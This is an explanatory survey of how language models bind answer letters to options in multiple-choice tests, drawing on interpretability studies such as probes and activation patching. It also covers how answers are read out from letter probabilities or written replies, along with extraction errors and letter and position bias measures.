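| Whirlpool bath | Puddle | Bucket | Whirlpool bath | Whirlpool bath | Puddle |
| Whirlpool bath | Bucket | Puddle | Whirlpool bath | Whirlpool bath | Puddle |
| Bucket | Puddle | Whirlpool bath | Bucket | Bucket | Puddle |
| Bucket | Whirlpool bath | Puddle | Whirlpool bath | Bucket | Puddle |
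| | | **PPA** | 5/6 = 83% | 2/6 = 33% | 6/6 = 100% |
| | | **Correct** | 83% | 33% | 0% |

PPA measures consistency rather than correctness, so the model that always picks the puddle has a perfect score even though it is never right. This is deliberate, because PPA was meant to measure binding separately from knowledge. It doesn't separate them completely, though. If a model gives two options nearly equal probability, a slight preference for a letter may decide its answer, which lowers its PPA even if it connects letters to options correctly.

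Robinson and colleagues give $1/n$ as the baseline, which is the lowest possible score. A model that always replies with the same letter gets this score. A model that picked an option at random for each ordering would average about 54% with three options and 36% with four, because one option usually comes up more often than the others by chance.

The PPA tests used 100 questions from OpenBookQA, each with four options and therefore 24 orderings, and the baseline was 25%. Codex and the larger of two Instruct models scored far higher than the other models. GPT-3 scored about half as high as those two, but higher than Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which is somewhat larger at 178 billion parameters. GPT-2, the smaller Instruct model and CodeParrot (GPT-2 trained further on code) all scored close to 25%. Random choice would give about 36%, so these three probably repeated the same letter most of the time.

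Solved examples in the prompt raised PPA across the models, most noticeably for GPT-3. Robinson and colleagues suspect that model size and further training both matter. Training on code might help because programs often refer to things by name or by position in a list, but CodeParrot did no better than GPT-2, so it is not enough by itself. The seven models differ in several ways at once, so we can't infer much more about causes by comparing them.

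### Questions that need no knowledge

A cleaner test of binding uses questions whose answer is in the prompt. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla a string, such as "concent", and asked which of four options was the same string. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models put their probability on the four letters but divided it about equally among them.

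The 7-billion model also had this trouble on MMLU. With five examples, it scored 26% by letter and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers, so the letter score understated its limited knowledge. The 70-billion model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, built a similar test about colours. A typical question is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four labelled colours. When the prompt listed no options, every model they tested named the colour with 100% accuracy, so a wrong letter on this task must come from the multiple-choice format. They put the right answer in each of the four positions and also tried the labels Q, Z, R, X and 1, 2, 3, 4.

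Many of the models were perfect or nearly perfect on colours but far from it on HellaSwag and MMLU. Wiegreffe and colleagues infer that the errors on those two datasets come from hard questions rather than failures of binding. That is probably right for most errors, but a one-word colour may be easier to connect with a letter than one of HellaSwag's long endings.

The colour task also shows when binding appears in training. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran it on saved versions of the base model Olmo 7B. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of about 652,000, though the same versions could still do poorly on the harder datasets. At step 100,000 the right letter had only a small lead over the others, and the lead kept growing for the rest of training.

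### Linear probes and activation patching

Researchers study how a model finds the letter by examining its internal calculations. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vector in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final token of the prompt determines the probability of each possible next token.

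A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these vectors. For a vector $r$, it computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot r + b$, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the sum predicts some property, such as whether the option that has just ended is the right one. If the probe also works on new prompts, the vectors contain information about that property, though the model may not use it.

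Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its vectors to choose a reply. Suppose one prompt calls for the reply A and another for B. Researchers run the model on the second prompt and store its vectors. They then run the first prompt again, replace one of its vectors with the stored one, and let the model finish. If the reply changes from A to B, the stored vector carried what the model needed to choose B. Repeating this for each layer and token shows where that information is.

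### The layers and heads that promote the letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied patching to pairs of prompts with the same question but a different option order. One layer at a time, they replaced the vector at the final token with the one from the other prompt. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, replacing it before layer 24 did not change which letter the model chose on the colour task. From layer 24 onwards, the model's choice switched to the letter from the other prompt. The same layer mattered most on HellaSwag, and a single attention head accounted for its effect.

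They also converted the vector after each layer into token probabilities, as though that layer were the last. The right letter's probability rose mainly at layers 26 and 29, slightly after the point where the patching results show that the model had the information. The feed-forward networks raised the probabilities of all the letters together, while attention heads raised the right one above the rest. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer noticeably affected the letters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed a similar pattern at different layers.

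The much larger Chinchilla 70B also relies mostly on a small part of its network to choose the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 of its 5,120 heads (64 in each of 80 layers) and 13 feed-forward networks accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of that letter. When they copied the output of these 45 components from one prompt into another, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the answers to the first prompt.

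Some of Chinchilla's attention heads, called Correct Letter heads, attend from the final token to the label of the right option and raise the probability of that letter. They depend on "content gatherer" heads in earlier layers, which attend to the end of the right option's text and bring information about it to the final token. Other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is right. Such a head could not identify the right option by itself, so good accuracy on MMLU may come from a mixture of components that bind letters to options and components that don't.

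Lieberum and colleagues then asked how a Correct Letter head recognises the right label. They guessed that it looks for "the $N$th item in a list". They could compress the head's matching signals to three dimensions without losing accuracy on the usual labels A, B, C and D. But when they replaced the labels with random capital letters, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the effect, and with the digits 1 to 4 the model itself did the task badly. The heads therefore seem to rely partly on position in the list and partly on the familiar letters.

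### From a place in the list to a letter

Unusual labels made the process easier to see in Olmo. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the correct label at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same at layer 23 of 28. Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched between prompts labelled with letters and prompts labelled with digits, keeping the correct answer in the same position. Olmo's reply now changed at layer 29 and not at layer 24. They suggest that layer 24 may determine the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

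Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study the inside of models. Suppose one prompt labels its options A to D, while another labels them Q, Z, R and X and has the right answer in fourth place. If the researchers copy only the answer's place from the second prompt into the first, the model should reply D, the fourth label in the first prompt. If they copy only the symbol, it should reply X. Because these replies differ, the experiment can separate the two kinds of information.

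For each layer, the researchers trained a method to find which part of the vector behaved like the place and which behaved like the symbol. The figures are the percentage of swaps in the best layer that gave the predicted reply.

| Task | Model | Copying the place | Copying the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Gemma-2 | 93 | 97 |
| Colours | Llama-3.1 | 91 | 100 |
| Colours | Qwen-2.5 | 100 | 95 |
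| ARC-Easy | Gemma-2 | 88 | 94 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1 | 84 | 99 |

High figures are less surprising because the method was trained to produce the predicted reply, and because the averages include easier pairs in which only the place or only the labels changed. But copying the whole vector, which involves no such training, gave the reply predicted from the answer's place in 68% to 99% of swaps on the colour task. All of these models evidently store the answer's place somewhere before they produce its letter.

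Models may also connect items in other ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how models retrieve linked items from a prompt, calls retrieval by place the prevailing view and proposes two alternatives. In a lexical mechanism, the model finds the group that contains the item in question and returns that item's partner. For example, it could find the letter beside "whirlpool bath" without using the option's place in the list. In a reflexive mechanism, the model retrieves an item through a pointer that comes from the item itself. The study examines how retrieval by place fails as the number of groups grows, so a model might handle a list of ten options differently from the lists of four in these experiments.

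### When the model settles on an option

A model that stores the answer's position first might do so before the prompt asks for an answer. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) investigated when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B choose an answer. They used 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions with the object's name removed ("This object is white. What color is this object?"), so that the models could not rely on knowing the object's usual colour. Each prompt listed four options on separate lines and ended in "Answer: (".

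They first trained a probe on the vector at the line break after each option, to predict whether the model would choose that option. It did poorly in early layers and well in later ones. The same probe, trained only on science questions, ranked the right colour first every time in the middle and late layers of both models. Both models therefore seem to mark each option as good or bad as soon as it ends, in much the same way for different subjects.

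A probe with four possible outputs was then used to predict the winning option from vectors after the whole list. At the line break that ends the list, before the word "Answer", the probe succeeded from the middle layers on. At the tokens of "Answer: (", it succeeded only in later layers.

In ordinary prompts the second option is always B, so this probe might have learned to detect either an option's position or its letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, left the option texts in place, and applied the probe without retraining it. Suppose the labels now run C, A, D, B from top to bottom and the second option is correct. A probe that detects position will output B, because B meant "second" in its training, while one that detects the letter will output A.

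At the end of the list, the probe's predictions tracked the option's position, and its accuracy at predicting the new letter fell sharply in every layer. Just before the reply, its predictions in late layers tracked the letter. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first picks an option and then converts it to a letter.

Their patching experiments support parts of this account and complicate others. To measure an effect, they used

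$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the score of the original prompt's answer letter before the model converts scores to probabilities. "Clean" is the run on the original prompt, "corrupt" the run on a version in which the right answer has a different letter, and "patched" the corrupt run with something copied in from the clean one. A value of 0 means that the copying did nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the original letter's score.

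They first copied only the good-or-bad mark at the line breaks, matching options by label. If A was right in the original prompt, option A in the altered prompt received the mark of a good option, even though its text was wrong. Faithfulness was 0.87 and 0.75 for Llama in the two versions of the test, and 0.45 and 0.38 for Qwen. When they matched options by text instead, the effect was close to zero in three of the four cases and slightly negative in the other.

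Wong and colleagues take this contrast to mean that the mark is tied to the label. A simpler explanation is that the right text already has a good mark in both prompts, so copying the mark from one to the other changes almost nothing. The experiment does show that the mark affects the reply, since moving it to a wrong option makes the model more likely to choose that option's letter.

In one test, two prompts had the same option texts in the same places and differed only in the labels of two options. Copying the whole vectors at the line breaks, matched by option text, restored the original letter with a faithfulness of 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. Since only the labels differed, the vector after an option probably also contains the option's label. If so, the model has partly connected the letter to the option as soon as it has read the option, and the late step retrieves that connection.

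The evidence that the model chooses a winner early is weaker. When Wong and colleagues copied the part of the vector that their four-way probe used, the effect was negligible at the end of the list and at the word "Answer", and rose sharply only at the last token before the reply. The probe can read the winner at the end of the list, but nobody has shown that the model uses it from there. The model might instead go back to the marks after each option to produce the letter, as the content gatherers in Chinchilla seem to do. Copying only a few dimensions may also have missed the information the model uses.

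Both models are small, ARC-Easy is an easy test, and all the prompts had the same layout. The experiments also provide little evidence about errors, because Mueller and colleagues left out questions that the model got wrong, and Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only between prompts that the model answered correctly. Other parts of the network may be involved when binding fails, for example when the model chooses A because it prefers that letter.

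### What reading from left to right means for comparison

A transformer that predicts the next token processes the prompt from left to right, so the vectors at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The vectors for "A. Puddle" are computed before the model reaches the whirlpool bath and are not revised afterwards, so they are the same whether the next option is better or worse.

The labelled format still lets the model compare options, but only at later tokens. While processing option B, the model can use what it has stored about option A. At the line break after the last option, and at "Answer:", it can use information about all of them. The model initially assesses the first option from the question alone, but it can assess the last option against all the others. It may therefore treat the same option differently depending on whether it comes first or last.

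A label also comes before its own option. The vector at the letter B can contain information about option A but none about option B, so Lieberum and colleagues expected Correct Letter heads to need outside information about which option is right. They point out, however, that the labels alone could be enough. Suppose the right answer, the whirlpool bath, is option B. The model has not yet read the right answer when it reaches the label B, but it has by the label C. A head could therefore find the right label by attending to the last one with no right answer before it. They think one head in Chinchilla may do something like this.

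The two smaller models show a pattern that such a method could use. Wong and colleagues found that the vectors at each label form separate groups depending on whether the previous option was right, most clearly in the middle layers on the colour task. In both models, the vectors for the first option looked different from the others, possibly because there is no earlier option to compare it with.

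Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, proposed a more general picture of comparison, based on 14 models and 12 datasets. For each layer, Eliasof put the vectors of all $T$ tokens into a matrix $H$ with $D$ columns, subtracted the average vector to get $\tilde{H}$, and computed a token covariance map:

$$C = \frac{1}{D}\,\tilde{H}\tilde{H}^{\top}.$$

Each entry of this $T \times T$ map describes how strongly the vectors of two tokens vary together. The map's effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum and later rose. In the late layers, the map showed stronger links between the question and the options and, on some kinds of task, between the options themselves. Eliasof interprets this as compression followed by comparison.

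The maps are weak evidence that the model compares options. Covariance is symmetric, so it can't show whether information about one option affected how the model processed another, and two options can have similar vectors just because their wording is similar. The same fall and rise appeared when models wrote open-ended text with no options in the prompt. However, replacing the options with placeholders of about the same length weakened the late links, so these links depend at least partly on the options' content.

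Around the point of greatest compression, Eliasof also copied the vectors of a replacement option into a prompt that contained a different option. The replacement then became the model's top choice in about one case in ten. This agrees with the finding that a model uses what it has stored at each option when it chooses.

These experiments scored the text of the options, so they do not test how the model links each option to its letter. Even the measurement of when the right answer begins to outscore the others gives little evidence about how the model compares options. Each option was scored at its own place in the list, given only the tokens before it, so the first option's score could not reflect any of the alternatives.

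## Reading the answer from letter probabilities or from written text

A readout is a method for turning a model's response to a labelled prompt, either its next-token probabilities or the text it writes, into a choice of one option. The choice of readout matters little for a base model whose prompt includes one or two solved examples, because the next token is almost always a letter. Instruction-tuned models often write something else first, and then two readouts of the same reply can give different answers.

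### Four readouts

Suppose a chatbot gets the question about the man who wants to be under water and writes, "Sure! A puddle is too shallow, so the answer is B." Suppose also that the probabilities for the first token of this reply are 0.95 for "Sure", 0.02 for "A", 0.01 for "B" and 0.005 for "C".

The readout that takes the least compute uses only the letter probabilities at this first position. The tester ignores "Sure", compares the three letters and records A, although the model went on to write B. Many testers also divide each letter's probability by the sum for all the letters, here 0.035. This gives 57%, 29% and 14%, which makes it look as if the model was about to reply with a letter.

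In the second readout, the model writes its reply and a program searches the text for a letter using regular expressions, which are patterns such as "answer is" followed by a capital letter. Here the program finds B. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, points out that if the reply is a single letter, this readout can differ from the letter probabilities only if the software picks tokens partly at random instead of always picking the most probable one.

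In the third readout, a second model receives the question, its options and the written reply, and identifies which option the first model chose. This also works for replies that contain no label, like "I'd go with the whirlpool bath".

The fourth reads a letter after a chain of thought. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), for example, prompts the model to think step by step and finish with "the answer is (X)". A program takes the last match, since the reasoning may mention several letters, and a second model reads the replies in which the program finds no match. A tester with access to the probabilities can instead add "Answer:" after the reasoning and compare each letter's probability there.

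### When the interface returns only 20 tokens

Anyone who runs an open model can read the probability of every token. A company that sells access to its model may return only the most probable tokens, often 20, and some answer letters may be missing from the list. Researchers can still identify the most probable letter if at least one is listed, but the list won't give them the whole distribution when others are missing.

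One such study is Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, which compares models' letter probabilities with people's answers to the World Values Survey in 59 countries. Their rule for missing letters follows an earlier study of opinion surveys by Santurkar and colleagues. Let $I$ be the set of returned tokens, $V$ the letters among them and $K$ the number of missing letters. The probability outside the list is

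$$r = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i \in I} p_i\Big),$$

and each missing letter provisionally gets

$$\min\Big(\frac{r}{K},\; \min_{v \in V} p_v\Big).$$

The last step divides the values for all the letters by their sum.

Suppose the list contains A with probability 0.50, B with 0.30 and 18 other tokens with a combined 0.12, while C and D are missing. This leaves 0.08 outside the list, which is split equally to give C and D 0.04 each. Without the 0.12 on other tokens, the four letters sum to 0.88, and dividing by this gives 56.8% for A, 34.1% for B and 4.5% each for C and D.

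The second formula also caps a missing letter's probability at that of the least probable letter in the list. If A had 0.90, B had 0.01 and the other tokens had 0.03 in total, splitting the remaining 0.06 equally would give C and D 0.03 each, so the cap would lower both to 0.01.

This cap is looser than it needs to be. A missing token can't be more probable than the least probable token in the list, whether or not that token is a letter. In the first example, 18 tokens share 0.12, so the least probable has at most 0.0067, and so do C and D. The rule gives them at least six times too much. Capping at the smallest probability in the whole list would leave C and D with at most 0.8% each. Jian and colleagues call the rule an approximation and acknowledge that the equal split sets no bound on an option's true probability.

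If the list contains no letters, the rule gives every option the same probability. A model that was about to refuse, or to begin with "Sure", then looks like one that considered the options equally likely.

### How often the first letter and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared letter probabilities with written answers for six instruction-tuned models. They used MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a set of Pew Research Center survey questions. To identify the option chosen in each written answer to the opinion questions, they trained a version of Mistral 7B on hand-labelled replies. It was correct for 99% of test replies, compared with 55% for simple text matching.

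The prompt for MMLU told the models to "only give a single letter". These are the results in percent:

| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |

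The two readouts can have similar accuracy and still often give different answers. For Mistral 7B v0.1, they differed on 15% of questions, but their accuracies were less than a point apart. In some of these cases both answers were wrong, and in the rest each readout was right about equally often. Such differences are tolerable when a tester only wants a total score, but they are worse for opinion surveys, where the individual choices are the result. On OpinionQA, the readouts differed in as many as 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and as few as 13.3% for Llama 2 70B.

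Some of these disagreements were refusals. Llama 2 7B refused to answer about half the opinion questions under one of the prompts, and all of MMLU's questions on moral scenarios. The first-token readout still records a letter for each. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the tester wants to know. A user would have got a refusal, so the letter misdescribes the model's behaviour, but it may still contain some information about what the model would choose if it had to.

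*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports the largest gap in accuracy. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU when its answers were read from first-token probabilities, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% when they were read from its written text. The two methods gave different answers on 56.8% of questions.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight somewhat newer instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU with 5,700 questions. Four people then read 1,000 of the MMLU-Redux replies and recorded which option, if any, each reply chose. The table shows how well each readout agreed with these human readings, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 for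 perfect agreement. xFinder-Llama is a model with 8 billion parameters trained to extract answers.

| Readout | No format instruction | Chain of thought | Format instruction | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

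Kappa gives a rough estimate of the mismatch rate. If the four letters were equally common, a kappa of 74.7 would mean that letter probabilities and human readers gave different answers on about 19% of replies, and a kappa of 94.1 would mean about 4%. Telling these models to reply in the form "Answer: B" therefore removed most of the disagreement. The instruction to give a single letter had not done so for the smaller Llama 2 models.

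### Why the reply starts with other words

After several questions that each end in "Answer:" and a letter, a base model naturally continues with another letter. An instruction-tuned model has learned from conversations, in which a reply may open with "Sure", restate the question or decline to answer. The software also puts the prompt inside a user's message, so the model begins a new message instead of continuing the line that ends in "Answer:".

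Some openings occur in only one family of models. In the follow-up study, Llama 2 always started with a space token, and Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" before the letter. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the results slightly more consistent across changes to the prompt, but still less consistent than the written answers.

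On the maths problems in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave 99.5% probability to a single first token, while its base model spread the probability more widely. When the researchers forced the tuned model to start with a less likely token, it solved about as many problems as before. These weren't multiple-choice questions, but the result suggests that an opening word may have little to do with the answer that follows.

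Stricter instructions somewhat reduce disagreement between the most probable letter and the written answer. On OpinionQA, asking for a reply that starts with a single letter reduced disagreement for five of the six models, compared with only asking them to select an option. Adding a sample question to the prompt mostly increased disagreement. The sample ended in "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so the sample mainly affected the first token.

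A more direct fix is to start the model's reply for it, for example with "The correct answer is", and read the next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) applied this to multiple-choice tests. *Scoring the Wrong Question*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows why a tester might need it even when the readout seems to be working. In their prompt, they quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

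Qwen3-4B started by answering the quoted question on 63 of 64 items. The five numbers permitted as replies had a median combined probability of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$, but dividing each number's probability by their sum still produced a normal-looking forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.493, no better than the 0.5 expected by chance. AUC here is the probability that a question the reader got right has a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.615. This opening also raised the median probability of the permitted replies above one half in all nine models tested with it.

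*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes failures in which the model is not about to give any of the candidate answers from failures in which it is about to give the wrong one. Dividing each candidate's probability by the candidates' total hides the first kind. A tester can still detect it by checking that total before dividing, checking whether the most probable token overall belongs to a candidate, or reading what the model goes on to write.

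The comparison can still be useful when the total is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, yet comparing the two predicted correctness well, with an AUC of 0.860. A low total is a reason to read some of the replies before trusting the score.

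The wording of the prompt strongly affects this total. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested five models and their instruction-tuned versions on three classification datasets and four multiple-choice ones. With minimal prompts, the candidates' probabilities ranged from $10^{-31}$ to $10^{-5}$. Clear instructions often raised them, and solved examples almost always did. On the multiple-choice datasets, clear instructions raised average accuracy by only about 3% but reduced the spread between differently worded prompts from 20–30% to 2–3%.

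### The space before the letter

A tester who reads letter probabilities has to decide which token counts as the letter. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a space in front, is token 423. The tester should read " D" if the prompt ends in "Answer:" and "D" if it ends in "Answer: ", which already includes the space. Researchers have used both prompts, which look the same to a person.

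Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared them on 15 models. All 15 scored higher on MMLU when the space and the letter formed one token, and the difference was statistically significant for all but two. The table shows four of the models, without examples in the prompt:

| Model | Space in the prompt, "D" | Space in the letter token, " D" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 63.9 |
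| Qwen 3 8B | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9 | 83.2 |

The differences are small, but large enough to change which model ranks first. On HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The joined token also made most models' confidence more reliable.

The likely reason is that tokenizers normally join a space to the letter after it, so in training "Answer:" is followed by " D" much more often than by a separate space and then "D". This frequency seems to matter more than whether the answer token matches the label in the list. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the two match for Llama 3.1 8B by putting a space before each listed label, a method from Gu and colleagues. Accuracy was 63.3%, slightly below the 63.9% without the match. The choice between joining and separating the space made no difference with the labels 1 to 4, because the tokenizer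 always separates the space from the digit. It also made almost no difference after a chain of thought, with scores of 69.6% and 70.1%.

The software that wraps a prompt for a chat model can also leave out a space that the model expects. In the forecasting test, Falcon 7B's most probable first token was a space or a line break on all 64 items, and Mistral 7B's was a bare space on 30. Adding the space to every option is not a safe fix, because the options may then all begin with the same space token and get identical first-token scores. This happened when Guo and colleagues added the space to five numerical ratings for Qwen3-4B. The options' total probability rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994, but only because they shared that token.

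### Errors in reading written answers

Written answers avoid the problem of unexpected openings, but the extraction method can introduce its own errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 instruction-tuned models to end with "Final answer:" and their choice. They graded the replies both with regular expressions and with a large language model, whose verdicts matched human verdicts 97.5% of the time.

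On multiple-choice questions, extracting answers with regular expressions lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and moved it down about 18 places among the 36 models. Gemma-3 27B's score changed by only 0.1 points. Of the points Qwen-3 32B lost, only 0.5 came from replies where the program found no answer. The rest were lost because the extracted answer had to match the key exactly, so "B. Whirlpool bath" would probably have failed against a key of "B". Bigger models were not always less affected, since Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 points.

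Looser patterns cause different mistakes. According to *ABCD* (2026), the evaluation code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter. If its earlier attempts fail, it takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. That range includes the pronoun "I", so "None of these fits, so I cannot choose" would be scored as option I. Most models rarely trigger this fallback, since about 98% of their replies in *ABCD*'s tests followed the expected format. For two DeepSeek models, however, the first pattern worked on only 70–80% of replies.

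The tester also needs a rule for replies without a readable choice. *StemBind* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, counts them as wrong. *ABCD* picks a random answer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) passes them to a second model and leaves out any that are still unclear. If a model answers 100 four-option questions, with 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 unreadable, it scores 60% when unreadable replies count as wrong, 62.5% on average when they are replaced with random answers, and 66.7% when they are left out. Leaving them out could favour a model that gives unreadable replies mainly on hard questions.

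Extraction errors can also hide an improvement in the answers. Molfese and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU-Redux. When regular expressions extracted the answers, the models averaged 57.6% with a chain of thought and 57.7% with a short reply in a fixed format. When xFinder extracted them, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%. The regular expressions had found no answer in 8.2% of the chain-of-thought replies, compared with 0.6% of the short ones. In science and mathematics, the gain from reasoning was 3.6 points with xFinder and 1.3 with regular expressions.

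xFinder has the opposite fault, since it finds answers where there are none. One reply explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, and concluded "B. Africa". The human readers marked such contradictions as invalid, but xFinder usually accepted the final letter. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies of this kind, and xFinder-Llama rejected only 1.9% of them. It rejected 10.9% of another 1,000 that argued for several options. They made these replies to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often xFinder errs on ordinary ones.

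An extraction model may answer the question itself. Given ambiguous MMLU-Redux replies in which the tested model chose no option, xFinder-Llama still returned a letter in up to 58.9% of cases, and about two thirds of those letters were correct. The same ability that helps an extraction model understand replies can add correct answers that the tested model never gave. With one of the prompts, a smaller version of xFinder returned a letter even more often, but it was right at about the rate of guessing.

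### Models that reason before answering

Letter probabilities at the first position are useless for a model that always begins with reasoning. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tried to read letter probabilities at the first token for six models. This worked on every question for four models, but on none of 425 questions for a reasoning model, whose first token was always the start of its reasoning block. For the sixth model, the returned tokens included all the option letters in only 55.4% of cases with four options and 32.8% with six.

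For reasoning models, it is better to let the reply finish, remove the reasoning block and look for a fixed phrase in what remains. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* has patterns for answers that follow a reasoning block, and records whether a pattern or a second model extracted each answer, so that readers can see how much the score depends on the second model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) also tries patterns first and, where they fail, asks a second model whether the end of the reply contains the correct option. If a reply reaches the length limit in the middle of its reasoning, it contains no answer. The Sapienza study allowed only 512 tokens, which is far too few for many reasoning models.

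With an open model, the tester can still read the letter probabilities after the model writes out its reasoning. These probabilities then depend on the particular argument it wrote, which affects how well they measure its confidence.

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities. According to *MORABLES*, in 2025 OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, but Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did not support this. In January 2026, a user on OpenAI's developer forum reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned token probabilities with reasoning switched off, though not when the reply had to follow a fixed data format (*GPT-5.1/5.2*). In March, another user quoted the error message from other GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*). A third traced the restriction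 back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*).

These are users' reports, and companies have released newer models since, so a tester should try requesting letter probabilities before designing a study around them. If the interface doesn't return them, the tester can ask each question many times and count the letters. This gives a rough distribution but takes far more requests. Jian and colleagues, who had to simulate 2,420 demographic groups for each model, used letter probabilities partly for this reason.

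## Preferences for particular letters and positions

A model may reply "A" partly because it tends to choose the letter A or the first option, even though the tester takes the reply to mean that option A seemed best. Selection bias is a tendency to choose certain labels or places in the list regardless of the options' content. Token bias is the part due to the label itself, and position bias is the part due to the option's place in the list.

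Ordinary prompts always put A first and D last, so they can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from research papers, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 questions. It may have favoured either the letter D or the last option.

Counting how often a system chooses each letter can exaggerate its bias. One system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, but it got 42 of the 50 right. At most 8 of its D replies were therefore wrong, so D was the right answer at least 14 times. A good measure of selection bias has to allow for how often each letter is right.

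### Two measures of selection bias

The first measure uses recall. The recall of a letter is the share of questions with that letter as the right answer that the model gets right. If $r_k$ is the recall of label $k$, $\bar r$ is the average recall and there are $n$ labels, the standard deviation of recalls is

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

Suppose a test has 400 questions, 100 for each correct letter, and a model gets 80 of the A questions right, 60 of the B questions, 60 of the C questions and 40 of the D questions. The average recall is 60%, the deviations from it are 20, 0, 0 and −20 points, and RStd is $\sqrt{800/4} \approx 14.1$ points. A model that always answered "A" would have recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and an RStd of 43.3 points.

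The other measure requires moving the answers. The tester puts the right answer in first place on every question and runs the test, then does the same for second place, and so on. If $e_k$ is the accuracy with every right answer in place $k$, the gap is

$$\Delta = \max_k e_k - \min_k e_k.$$

If the model in the example scored 80%, 60%, 60% and 40% in the four runs, its gap would be 40 points.

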